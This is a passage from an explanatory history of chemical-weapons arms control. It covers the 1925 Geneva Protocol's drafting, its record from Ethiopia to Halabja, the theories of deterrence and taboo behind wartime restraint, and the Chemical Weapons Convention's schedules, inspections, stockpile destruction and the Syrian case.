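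### The fear of being left without a reply

Countries without a chemical industry had a more pressing objection. Colonel Tevfik of Turkey argued that a state with such an industry would always have the advantage in war, and that if one side used gas, the other should have the right to use it too. A state without the industry would need to import gas to do so. Greece wanted the whole treaty to be judged by whether it treated producers and non-producers equally. Poland worried about the Soviet Union, which had refused to attend and had signed none of the agreements on gas.

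According to The Trench, several European governments in the 1920s thought that selling gas technology to weaker states made them all safer, because they feared one country having a near monopoly.

Some producers also opposed the trade ban. On 20 May, before the military committee had debated it, the British delegate Colonel Lowe telegraphed his conclusions to London. The telegram is preserved in the British Library's *Arms Traffic Convention* (1925) file. He thought the ban would not affect whether armies used gas, would leave non-producing countries exposed to an unscrupulous enemy, and would seriously disrupt legitimate trade. As a producer, Britain risked nothing by voicing concern for non-producing countries, but those countries were making the same argument.

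General de Marinis of Italy said that banning the trade in gas mattered far less than banning its use. If using gas were illegal, a country that could not buy it would at least have other countries' promise not to use it.

### From an export clause to a protocol

The delegates could not agree whether gas was already illegal, which mattered because the draft treaty allowed states to license exports only of arms whose use international law did not prohibit. Hungary's delegate pointed to Article 171. Titus Komarnicki, a Polish lawyer, regarded the Washington treaty as an attempt to turn a moral condemnation into law. The legal committee could not settle the question and on 20 May sent back a list of options. De Marinis said that no rule of international law prohibited gas.

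On 27 May the military committee unanimously recommended leaving the subject to a special conference of all states, which it hoped would include the Soviet Union. Its members said they had no instructions to negotiate a general ban on use. In a telegram of 3 June, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Burton)*, the U.S. State Department suggested a fallback resolution that merely expressed the hope that states would try to prohibit exports of war gas.

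The mood changed on 5 June, when Colonel Lohner of Switzerland argued that the conference could declare gas already illegal instead of only promising a future ban. Burton took up the idea and, noting that more than forty states were present, proposed opening the Washington wording to every country's signature. He added that if the conference could not act, President Coolidge was ready to call one that would. The Hawera Star's *Arms Conference* (1925) presented this to New Zealand readers as close to an ultimatum. Almost every delegate who spoke supported Burton.

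The drafting committee produced a text within days but forgot to include germ weapons. On 8 June Sosnkowski gave a speech about cholera, plague and secret agents carrying microbes, and asked the committee to restore the ban on germ weapons. Burton had no instructions on this but accepted immediately. The conference approved the final text on 10 June, and delegates who had authority from their governments signed it on 17 June.

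The delegates turned the proposal for a general ban on use into a finished text in five days by copying a clause that the great powers had already signed. A ban on making or holding gas would have needed a new text and a disarmament mandate, which an arms trade conference did not have. Delegates expected to return to the question of production at a later disarmament conference, which Zanders says is why they called the document a protocol and not a treaty.

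Dual use was an obstacle to banning possession, but even a perfect definition of a war chemical would probably not have produced such a ban in June 1925. None of the wartime powers had offered to give up its gas, and their officers had been advising against it since 1920.

### What the Protocol's words do

The Protocol covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and all similar liquids, materials and devices. It applies to gas from a cylinder as well as gas from a shell. This is a great improvement on the 1899 Declaration, which covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread harmful gases.

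The Protocol's preamble states that treaties binding most of the world's powers had already prohibited gas. This was doubtful, because the conference's lawyers had been unable to agree on it three weeks earlier, the Washington treaty was not in force, and the peace treaties disarmed only the defeated countries. Several governments did not want the League to make new laws of war, but according to Zanders they let the Protocol through because its main clause repeated a prohibition that other treaties already contained.

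The Protocol binds its parties only "as between themselves", so each pair of them has a separate agreement. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons in July 1925 that it would come into force between states as they ratified it, according to Hansard (1925). If an outsider joins a war, the parties' promises to each other still hold, whereas the participation clause of 1899 would have released them all.

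The reciprocity reservations undid part of this improvement, because they also covered the conduct of a state's allies. A country could keep its word and still lose its protection because an ally had used gas. In a war between two large coalitions, like the one that had just ended, a single attack could release most of the armies involved. (Most parties have since withdrawn these reservations, according to Zanders, so as not to contradict the later treaties on chemical and germ weapons.)

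A bargain of this kind depends on knowing who broke it first, but the Protocol gave nobody the job of finding out. It created no inspectors or court and set no penalties. Witnesses to a gas attack cannot always establish which side used gas first. Germany had been able to point to French tear gas in 1915, and the Washington experts had warned that armies might mistake the fumes of ordinary explosives for a gas attack.

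The Protocol also set no limit on gas stocks. The right to retaliate gave governments a reason to keep them, because a state with no gas could not reply in kind, as the small countries had pointed out at Geneva.

The Protocol came into force in February 1928 without the United States. In 1922 the Senate had approved the Washington treaty without a dissenting vote, according to *Primary Documents*, an online collection on the First World War. The Protocol's gas clause was nearly the same, but the army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry campaigned against it, and the full Senate never voted on the Protocol, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on arms control. The United States, which had proposed the ban, therefore had no obligations under it, and the parties had none towards the United States.

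## Where did the Geneva Protocol hold, where did it fail, and why?

In the sixty years after the Geneva Protocol came into force in 1928, armies used poison gas repeatedly in Ethiopia, China and Yemen, and in the Iran-Iraq War. But the main armies of Europe fought the Second World War without it. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and governments disagreed about whether the Protocol covered them.

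| Case | Parties to the Protocol | Could the victim reply in kind? | Scale | Response of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Both; Ethiopia joined as the war began | No | Several hundred tonnes of gas, by most estimates | League protests; weak sanctions, imposed for the invasion and lifted in 1936 |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | China only | No | Up to 2,091 reported uses; roughly 37,000 to 80,000 casualties | League protests; American threats; no charges at the Tokyo trial |
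| Europe, 1939–45 | The main European powers, but not the United States | Yes | Accidents and a few isolated incidents | Threats of retaliation on both sides |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Egypt only | No | Perhaps 1,500 deaths | A public protest by the Red Cross; no UN action |
| United States in Vietnam, 1961–71 | Neither | No | Tear gas in large amounts; about 73 million litres of herbicide | A UN vote against the American reading of the Protocol |
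| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Both | Hardly | Tens of thousands of casualties | UN investigations and condemnations; no sanctions |
| Iraq against the Kurds, 1987–88 | Iraq only; the Kurds had no state | No | About 5,000 dead in one town, and dozens of other attacks | Very little |

### Ethiopia and China

Italy had been a party to the Protocol since 1928. It invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and began using gas on unprotected soldiers and civilians that December. Red Cross doctors documented the injuries, and Emperor Haile Selassie protested to the League of Nations. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, writing in Friedrich and colleagues, calls the response of League members "uneven and tepid". The League had already imposed sanctions for the invasion, but they left out oil, which Italy needed most. Italy won the war in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions that summer.

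Colonial powers had already used gas against people they ruled, including Spain against rebels in Morocco in the 1920s and Italy in Libya. The Protocol did not protect colonies, but Ethiopia was a sovereign state, a League member and a party to the Protocol, so its legal case was as clear as any country's could have been.

China's legal case was weaker because Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. The first report of Japanese gas came on 18 July 1937, eleven days after the war began. Japan mostly used tear gas and a sneezing agent it called "special smoke", but it also used lethal gases. In a battle at Ichang in October 1941, Japanese guns fired gas shells for more than four hours and aircraft dropped over 300 gas bombs. An American officer who investigated confirmed 1,600 casualties, 600 of them dead. The historian Walter Grunden, who describes the battle in Friedrich and colleagues,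 warns that the totals for the whole war are hard to document. Counts of separate attacks range from 886 to 2,091.

After the war, China tried to bring charges over Japan's gas and plague attacks at the Allied tribunal in Tokyo. Guillemin found that the prosecutors dropped the charges under the influence of a few American military intelligence officials, when the United States was collecting Japanese weapons research and beginning to treat Japan as an ally.

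### The Second World War in Europe

Britain and Germany promised each other in September 1939 not to use gas first, and then prepared to use it. By 1945 the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany about 70,000 and Britain about 40,000, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). Germany also had nerve gases, which Allied intelligence knew almost nothing about.

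Nobody deliberately used these stocks on a large scale on a European battlefield. (Germany murdered millions of Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers, but the Protocol covered only fighting between states.) The restraint was less principled than it looks. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, says the Allies would only ever have used gas if the enemy used it first. That was the declared policy, but Britain twice considered going first.

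In June 1940, with a German invasion expected, the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, proposed using gas on the landing beaches even if the Germans had not used it first. The Herald quotes one of his own generals, Henderson, who wrote that some would wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". The director of home defence objected that Britain would give up the moral advantage of keeping its promise in return for a minor surprise, and that the country was too crowded to bear the retaliation. Churchill, the prime minister, sided with Dill, but the Germans never landed.

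Churchill returned to the subject on 6 July 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London. He told his military chiefs that he might ask them to "drench Germany with poison gas", though only if it were a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He thought it absurd to consider morality, since everybody had used gas in the previous war. Bombing open cities had been forbidden in that war but now everybody did it, a change he compared to fashions in skirt lengths.

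The chiefs replied later that month that they could hit twenty German cities with one gas or sixty with another, but they advised against it. They warned that Germany would retaliate against London and perhaps against Allied prisoners, and that using gas in France would slow the Allied armies and turn the French against them. Churchill's adviser General Ismay added that the Nazis could control a gassed population, whereas the British public might be less docile. Churchill said he was not convinced but could not defeat "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Religious objections had little influence on the decision, because the chiefs' case was entirely military.

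### Yemen and Vietnam

Egypt sent an army to Yemen to support a new republic against royalist fighters, and its aircraft attacked royalist villages with gas from 1963 to 1967. Iddon's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen* lists Yemen among the few wars since 1918 with substantial chemical attacks, but the attacks there are much less well documented than those in the other wars. The usual estimate is about 1,500 deaths. Egypt, a party to the Protocol since 1928, denied the attacks. Yemen did not join until 1971. Red Cross doctors examined victims in 1967 and the ICRC protested publicly, but the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, said he had no power to deal with the matter.

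The American government could not easily complain about Egypt because it was defending its own use of chemicals in Vietnam. In November 1961 President Kennedy approved limited herbicide spraying, to clear forest cover and later to destroy crops. His military chiefs had warned that destroying crops could bring accusations of chemical or biological warfare. American and South Vietnamese aircraft eventually sprayed some 26,000 square kilometres, about 15 per cent of South Vietnam. The biologist Matthew Meselson describes in Friedrich and colleagues how, in October 1969, he showed President Nixon's science adviser a study linking one of the herbicides to birth defects in mice and rats. The adviser telephoned the Pentagon, and the government restricted the chemical that day. Nixon announced the end of the programme in December 1970.

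Tear gas caused a longer dispute. When reporters revealed in 1965 that it was being used in Vietnam, Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that police forces everywhere used it and that this was not gas warfare. General Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, had made the same argument to an American interrogator in 1946, when asked how the use of tear gas in China complied with international law.

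### Why the United States ratified only in 1975

The Senate first considered the Protocol in 1926. General Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, urged ratification because he feared that any use of gas would lead to the poisoning of whole civilian populations. Amos Fries, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, had been telling the public that gas "is not horrible", according to History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* Senator David Reed argued that the ban would force Americans to blow up or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought, instead of blinding them for an hour and disarming them. The treaty stayed in committee until President Truman withdrew it in 1947.

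In November 1969 Nixon promised that the United States would never be the first to use lethal gas, and renounced germ weapons altogether. The next August he sent the Protocol back to the Senate, but said it did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

The Protocol's text could support either side of the dispute over tear gas. The English version bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which seems to include every gas. The equally authentic French version says *similaires* ("similar") instead of "other", which suggests that it bans only gases like the first two kinds. In 1930 Britain and France both said that tear gas was covered. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered all chemical agents in war. Only Australia, Portugal and the United States voted against. In 1970 Britain exempted one type of tear gas, which its own troops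 were using in Northern Ireland.

The American government argued that tear gas saved lives because soldiers could clear a bunker or a crowd without shooting. Critics replied that soldiers in Vietnam often used it to drive people out of shelter and then shot them. They also feared escalation. Armies under fire cannot easily tell one gas from another, and in the First World War they had gone from tear gas to chlorine within nine months.

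The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under William Fulbright, refused to approve the treaty with Nixon's interpretation attached, and waited four years. By late 1974 American troops had left Vietnam, so the military had less to lose, and President Ford's officials offered a compromise. The government kept its legal opinion but gave up the first use of herbicides and tear gas as a matter of policy. It made exceptions for herbicides around American bases and for tear gas used defensively, such as to control prisoners or rescue airmen. The Senate approved the Protocol that December without opposition, and Ford ratified it in January 1975, almost fifty years after Theodore Burton proposed it.

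### Iraq against Iran and the Kurds

Iraq committed the worst breach of the Protocol by one party against another. It invaded Iran in 1980, and from 1983 it used gas, including nerve gas, against Iranian troops. Iran complained to the UN, whose experts confirmed the use of gas in 1984. In March 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name but imposed no sanctions. The United States and several European governments considered Iran the greater danger and went on supporting Iraq. Western companies had also sold Iraq much of the equipment and raw material for making the gas. In 1985 Australia convened a group of supplier states to coordinate export controls, which the 1925 conference had given up on.

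On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, where people had been hiding in cellars from ordinary bombing. The psychologist Karin Mlodoch, in Friedrich and colleagues, gives the usual estimate of 5,000 dead, and a Human Rights Watch researcher collected the names of 3,200. Iraq used gas in dozens of other places that year during its campaign to destroy the Kurdish countryside. The gas drove villagers out in panic, and soldiers then rounded them up, deporting and killing many. Foreign journalists photographed Halabja within days, so governments could not claim ignorance. The Security Council's resolution that May condemned chemical weapons but called on both Iran and Iraq to refrain from using them.

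### Fear of retaliation

All the armies that used lethal gas on a large scale between 1925 and 1988 used it on people who could not retaliate with gas. Japan is the best evidence that this was deliberate. Its army used gas some two thousand times in China but hardly used it against the Americans in the Pacific. Grunden cites a couple of exceptions on Guadalcanal in January 1943, probably the work of desperate men. In the summer of 1944 the army withdrew its gas munitions from the front so that no isolated unit could provoke the Americans by using them.

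Tojo told his interrogators that he had feared American industry, and that Roosevelt's public warning in 1943 had strengthened that fear. He was awaiting trial and lied about much else, but the withdrawal of the munitions supports this claim. The Allies also feared retaliation. In 1943 the head of the American Chemical Warfare Service, General Porter, asked to use gas on Japanese-held islands. The army refused, mainly because Germany might then use gas against the landings in France. Churchill thought the same fear held the Germans back. "What is to their detriment is to our advantage," he wrote in the July 1944 minute. *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013), by the British politician Julian Lewis, quotes this line to argue that mutual deterrence was the whole explanation.

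Threats to retaliate on another country's behalf worked less well. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that the United States would treat gas attacks on China as attacks on itself and retaliate "in full measure". Japan's use of lethal gas in China rose over the following year. The United States did not have enough gas in the Pacific to carry out the threat and never retaliated.

The summer of 1945 is the hardest case to explain by deterrence. Germany had surrendered, so it could no longer retaliate in Europe. Japan had made about 7,500 tons of gas, against America's 135,000, and had lost control of the air. Neither Japan nor the United States was a party to the Protocol. American commanders expected terrible losses in an invasion, and General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Japanese troops dug into caves. General MacArthur saw "no reason why we should not use gas right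 now". The United States still did not use it, although it was burning Japanese cities and soon dropped two atomic bombs on them. The evidence is limited because the war ended before any invasion. By then nearly 40 per cent of Americans favoured using gas, up from about a quarter in late 1943, and American Heritage suggests that President Truman might have given way if the fighting had lasted into the winter.

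*Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, lists other wars in which a state did not use gas even though its enemy could not retaliate with it, including the Korean War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. It also lists the French war in Algeria, but that inclusion now looks like a mistake, because the historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented French units pumping toxic irritants into caves there, with fatal results.

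### Armies that did not want gas

Most officers disliked gas, and this may have mattered as much as fear did. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, argues that an army's beliefs about how to fight determine which weapons it will hold back. German generals planned to win by moving fast, and gas slowed an advance, clogged supply lines and needed central control. British officers saw gas as a chemists' weapon that had spoiled the last war, and Britain's air force preferred explosives and fire bombs.

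Legro's best evidence is how the two sides treated accidents. In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish leadership had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 the Germans received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve men with mustard burns, but judged the evidence insufficient. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. About a thousand civilians died, many of them from the gas, and the Allies tried to keep it secret. British officials also played down reports of gas from China.

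Britain reacted very differently to bombing than to gas. When twelve German aircraft strayed off course and bombed London in August 1940, Churchill sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin the next night, although there was good reason to suspect a mistake. Legro attributes the difference to the British air force's belief in strategic bombing. Nobody with influence believed as strongly in gas.

Dislike of gas also left armies badly prepared for it. Legro (2000) points out in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that Germany had few of its newest agents in usable form when the war began and was short of raw materials. Unreadiness reinforces itself, because an army without good gas weapons does not plan around them and so has no reason to ask for better ones.

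Japan is a problem for this theory, which Legro tested mainly on Britain and Germany. The Japanese army had one set of beliefs, one gas school and one stock of weapons, but it used gas freely against the Chinese and almost never against the Americans. Its opinion of gas cannot explain the difference. The First World War also fits the theory poorly, because German and British officers disliked gas in 1915 and used it anyway. Military dislike of gas probably does most to limit escalation when leaders are already reluctant. It may fail when commanders are desperate, as Dill was in 1940, or see a use for gas that outweighs their distaste.

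### The taboo

Price and Tannenwald's argument centres on why fear of retaliation would have stopped both sides in the Second World War from using gas when it did not stop them from bombing cities. They argue that both sides must have already seen gas as a different kind of weapon, one that might not be used at all, before they could treat its use as a line not to cross. They call this a taboo and think it grew partly by luck, because later bans relied on an 1899 declaration that few delegates had expected to matter. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas services exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public into wanting a ban.

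Roosevelt's policy is the best evidence that the taboo affected decisions. In June 1943 he said that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, nearly the wording of the preamble to the Protocol, which the United States had not ratified. He promised that the country would "under no circumstances" use gas first. This promise made it hard for the army to plan for first use and harder for Truman to permit it. When Marshall pressed for gas in June 1945, Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, cited Roosevelt's promise in reply. Leahy had earlier told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of".

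The Protocol may also have worked indirectly, by keeping armies unready. Zanders (2015), in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, argues that the ban on use made gas marginal to military planning, so armies kept the technology but gradually forgot how to fight with it. If so, some of what Legro credits to military culture was an effect of the Protocol, though nobody has found a way to measure how much.

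Iraq is the hardest case for this account. It used gas for five years in the 1980s, when the taboo should have been at its strongest, and the governments that professed to uphold the taboo went on helping Iraq. Price and Tannenwald answer that the taboo had always been strongest between countries that regarded each other as civilised. Italy had excused its use of gas by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve "the rank of a civilized nation". In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that views on gas differed and that they lived "on a civilized continent".

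This answer is hard to test because the countries Europeans called uncivilised were also the ones without gas. Ethiopia would have been a safe target for Italy under either explanation. Only cases in which a strong state spared a weak one help distinguish the two explanations. These cases favour the taboo, but they are few, and each has another possible explanation. In Korea, for example, the Soviet Union might have supplied gas to the other side. Fear of retaliation therefore best explains whom armies gassed, but it does not explain why they so rarely gassed enemies who could not retaliate. Explaining that seems to require some mixture of taboo and military distaste.

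### What the Protocol achieved when states broke it

In 1915 Germany openly defended its gas cloud as lawful. Later users mostly hid what they did or called it something else. Japanese generals said that treaties did not cover "special smoke", Egypt denied using gas at all, and Iraq admitted it only in the last year of the war, when it claimed a right to defend its territory. None of them argued, as officers had in the 1920s, that gas was a humane weapon. This did not help the victims much, but it left the rule intact after each breach. According to Zanders, most governments and lawyers now think the rule binds every state, including those that never joined the Protocol.

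The Protocol also gave the UN a basis for investigations. In the early 1980s, when the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in South-East Asia, there was no trusted body to settle the claim. Many scientists came to believe that the supposed poison, known as yellow rain, was bee droppings. In 1982 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange expert inquiries into possible breaches of the Protocol, and from 1984 he sent teams to the Iran-Iraq war. In 1987 the Assembly made this a standing arrangement that any member state could ask him to use.

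These teams could establish that somebody had used gas, a task the League had left to Red Cross doctors and the victims' own governments. But they could go only where a government let them in. On 26 August 1988, days after the fighting between Iran and Iraq stopped, the Security Council encouraged the Secretary-General to promptly investigate any new allegation. The day before, Iraq had begun gassing Kurdish villages near the Turkish border. Several governments asked for a UN inquiry, and Iraq refused to admit one.

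## What did inspections add after 1993?

When Iraq turned away the UN's investigators in 1988, diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a ban on possessing gas for sixteen years. The talks had first covered both gas and germ weapons, but in 1972 governments banned germ weapons separately in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and promised to keep working on gas. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide published before the talks ended, explains why negotiators did not copy the 1972 text. The United States and Britain in particular thought gas had more military value than germs, because armies had used it repeatedly and officers considered germs too unpredictable for the battlefield. Giving up gas on trust was therefore riskier, so a ban would need a way to check what other countries were doing.

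### Why a possession ban became possible

The talks achieved little in the 1970s, when, according to Bernauer, governments were not very systematic or determined in pursuing them. In 1980 the negotiators set up a special committee, and in 1984 they agreed on the outline of a shared draft, which they called the "rolling text". The GGE now uses the same name for its own draft. Verification was the main obstacle. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but not whether a chemical plant is making pesticide or nerve gas, and the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors look.

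In April 1984 George Bush, then the US vice-president, went to Geneva to present an American draft treaty built around the challenge inspection, which would let inspectors go anywhere at any time without the government concerned being able to refuse them. Smithson calls the idea "nothing short of revolutionary" in *Still Rudderless*, an essay on the treaty's first two years. The two superpowers had not yet carried out even a routine inspection of each other's weapons under a treaty. The offer carried little risk for Washington as long as Moscow was certain to reject it.

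In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva conference that his government would accept mandatory challenge inspections. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Soviet proposals on chemical weapons and arms in space* described the earlier Soviet refusal as one of the chief obstacles to a total ban. By that December, the Federation of American Scientists described a plan under which inspectors would arrive within 48 hours of a request. The same month the superpowers signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that let each inspect the other's bases, and visits began in mid-1988. The American government now had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at its own secret sites, and by 1991 it was arguing for weaker rules than it had proposed.

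Iraq's use of gas had made the Geneva Protocol look inadequate. In January 1989, ten months after the attack on Halabja, 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the Protocol and called for a complete ban. But the meeting also showed that several Arab governments did not want to give up gas while Israel kept nuclear weapons. Egypt still gives this as its reason for staying outside the CWC.

American chemical companies campaigned against the Protocol in the 1920s, but at a conference in Canberra in September 1989, industry representatives backed the ban. Western firms' sales to Iraq had embarrassed the industry, and few companies still earned much from war gases. Companies did worry about the cost of complying, lost production during inspections and the theft of trade secrets. Standfield (2021) notes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the negotiators consulted them regularly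 and wrote confidentiality rules to satisfy them.

The end of the Cold War made chemical stocks easier to give up. Congress had already ordered the destruction of the old American stock in 1985, as a condition of funding new weapons. In June 1990 the two superpowers agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, took this as a signal to finish the global treaty quickly, though a deal between the superpowers could also have made a global treaty seem less urgent. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition defeated Iraq without using gas. That May Bush, by now president, said that the United States would give up even the right to retaliate with gas once the treaty was in force. He also dropped a demand to keep 2 per cent of the American stock until every country with gas had joined.

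The Soviet reversal probably mattered most, because a possession ban with inspections was not possible without it. But negotiators needed another five years after Shevardnadze's speech. According to *A prospect of chemical disarmament* (Sims, 1993), the whole negotiation took 21 years. More than 120 states signed the CWC in Paris in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997.

### A ban defined by purpose

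The CWC had to solve the dual-use problem that defeated the trade ban of 1925. It did so with the general purpose criterion, which Zanders traces to a May 1932 report by a special commission for the League of Nations disarmament conference. The commission proposed banning the military use of all toxic chemicals, including tear gas, and then exempting a few legitimate purposes. It refused to define chemical weapons by how deadly they were or what they were made of, since chemists would keep inventing new ones. The proposal allowed research on protection against gas but prohibited making gas as a deterrent.

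A British draft treaty of March 1933 applied this to factories. It banned the possession of substances "exclusively suited" to chemical warfare. If a substance also had peaceful uses, the draft banned possession only "with intent" to break the rule. The conference broke up the following year without a treaty.

Article II of the CWC treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A waterworks may keep chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army loads it into a bomb. A warehouse full of chlorine that nobody can explain also counts as a chemical weapon. The clause about types and quantities makes the rule usable because inspectors who cannot see an owner's intentions can still measure the stock and ask what it is for.

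The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Zanders argues that it works only because the law already forbade the use of gas, so governments could start from prohibition and argue about the exceptions. The delegates of 1925 lacked that advantage because their lawyers could not agree whether gas was illegal.

### Following a factory through the system

Nobody can inspect every toxic chemical. According to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, the negotiators therefore based inspections on three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that armies had used or made. Late in the talks, they added a fourth category for ordinary chemical plants.

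| Category | What it contains | What governments must do |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | War gases and their closest ingredients, with almost no civilian use | Hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection, and admit inspectors |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients of war gases that also have modest commercial uses | Declare plants that handle more than a set amount; inspectors visit the larger ones |
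| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including phosgene, a gas of the First World War | The same, with much higher thresholds |
| Other chemical plants | Plants making large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | Declare them; inspectors visit a selection |

Suppose a factory uses a solvent that goes into ballpoint ink. The solvent could also be used to make a war gas, so it is on Schedule 2. Because the factory handles more than a tonne a year, the company must report its figures to its government's National Authority. The government sends the OPCW a declaration for the past year within 90 days of the year's end and a forecast for the coming year at least 60 days before it starts.

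The factory is also open to inspection if it exceeds ten tonnes a year. The government gets at least 48 hours' notice, and the visit lasts up to four days. After the managers explain what the plant does, the inspectors walk through it and compare its equipment, purchases, production and sales with the declaration. If the factory bought forty tonnes of solvent but used only thirty in its ink, the company has to explain the other ten. The inspectors also look for signs that the plant has made anything on Schedule 1. They may take samples but seldom do. The OPCW planned only six sampling missions among its 200 industry inspections in 2025. The company may protect trade secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. If the figures still do not add up, the OPCW asks the government to explain, and its Executive Council of 41 states can take the matter further.

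The system checks whether declarations are honest, so it works only for declared sites. The OPCW has no record of a hidden workshop and so will not choose it for a routine visit. Some governments may not know what their own companies hold. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (November 2025) reported that 62 of the 193 parties still had incomplete legislation, or none, to carry out the treaty.

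The United States was slow to comply too. Two years after the CWC came into force, it had opened its military sites but had not declared its chemical industry, which Smithson calls a breach of the treaty. Italy, China, France and Germany were among the governments that threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until it declared its industry.

Industry inspections rose from 28 in 1997 to 241 a year by 2014, according to *The CWC at 25*, a study of the treaty's first quarter-century. More than half of the inspections were at plants in the fourth category, because a modern chemical plant can switch products, as Professor Zanetti had warned in 1925. The number fell during the pandemic, and the OPCW did not plan to return to 241 a year until 2027.

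### Destroying the stocks

Eight countries declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Together they held more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, including about 40,000 in Russia and 28,000 in the United States. Inspectors counted the weapons in storage, sealed them and watched their destruction, so that no country could keep its real shells and destroy harmless ones instead.

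Inspectors and American officials quarrelled over how inspections should be done. The officials suggested that inspectors tag only two shells in each storage building, and the two sides settled on three. Smithson objects that three tags could not confirm both gases if a building held shells filled with two different ones. The officials also refused, citing safety, to let inspectors weigh large containers of gas, although industry routinely weighs containers of the same type. On one early visit the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter, and their hosts would neither lend them one nor let them buy one in a nearby shop.

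None of the countries with stocks met the treaty's first deadline for destroying everything, in 2007. The parties extended it to 2012, the longest delay the treaty permitted. When Libya, Russia and the United States could not meet that date either, the other parties let them set their own deadlines, with only Iran voting against. Russia and Libya finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) then recorded the end of all declared stockpiles.

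Some older weapons remain. Japan left large quantities of gas munitions in China in 1945. By October 2025 search teams had recovered 170,762 items, and inspectors had verified the destruction of 133,659 of them. In November 2026 China again accused Japan of missing its deadlines, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

The treaty's strongest result is the destruction of chemical stockpiles, which no earlier gas treaty came close to achieving. Inspections were not the only cause, because Congress had ordered much of the American destruction before the treaty existed. But the American and Russian governments each had to destroy a stockpile that had deterred the other for decades, and with inspectors at every depot, neither had to rely on the other's word.

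### The inspection nobody has asked for

Challenge inspections were supposed to find what countries did not declare. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows only specially designated inspectors to carry them out. The final rules are weaker than those in Bush's 1984 draft. The Executive Council has twelve hours to vote, by a three-quarters majority, to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive. The inspected country can negotiate over which rooms the team sees, and it has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the disputed area.

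No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, according to *The CWC at 25*, and the Director-General's long account of the OPCW's work in November 2025 mentions none. Smithson had called these inspections untested in 1999. Governments may fear that inspectors would find nothing and so clear a guilty country, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return. A convincing request might also reveal what their spies know. The United States gave other governments another reason for doubt when Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the treaty. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow.

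No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it is hard to say how much the threat of one deters cheating. Successful deterrence would leave little evidence. But several times since 2013, governments have strongly suspected another party of hiding chemical weapons, and each time they chose other methods.

### Detecting a breach

Syria has been the hardest test of the inspection system. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC the next month, under threat of American air strikes, and declared a stock of about 1,300 tonnes, most of which left the country for destruction. From 2014 a special OPCW team tried to confirm the declaration but never could. The government went on using gas, mostly chlorine, which it could lawfully own.

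Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. By November 2025 they had confirmed that the old government had deliberately left important parts of its programme out of its declaration. In May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets at sites that were not among the 26 locations Syria had declared (Associated Press, 2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, puts the total at more than seventy and says the teams also found ingredients for sarin. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

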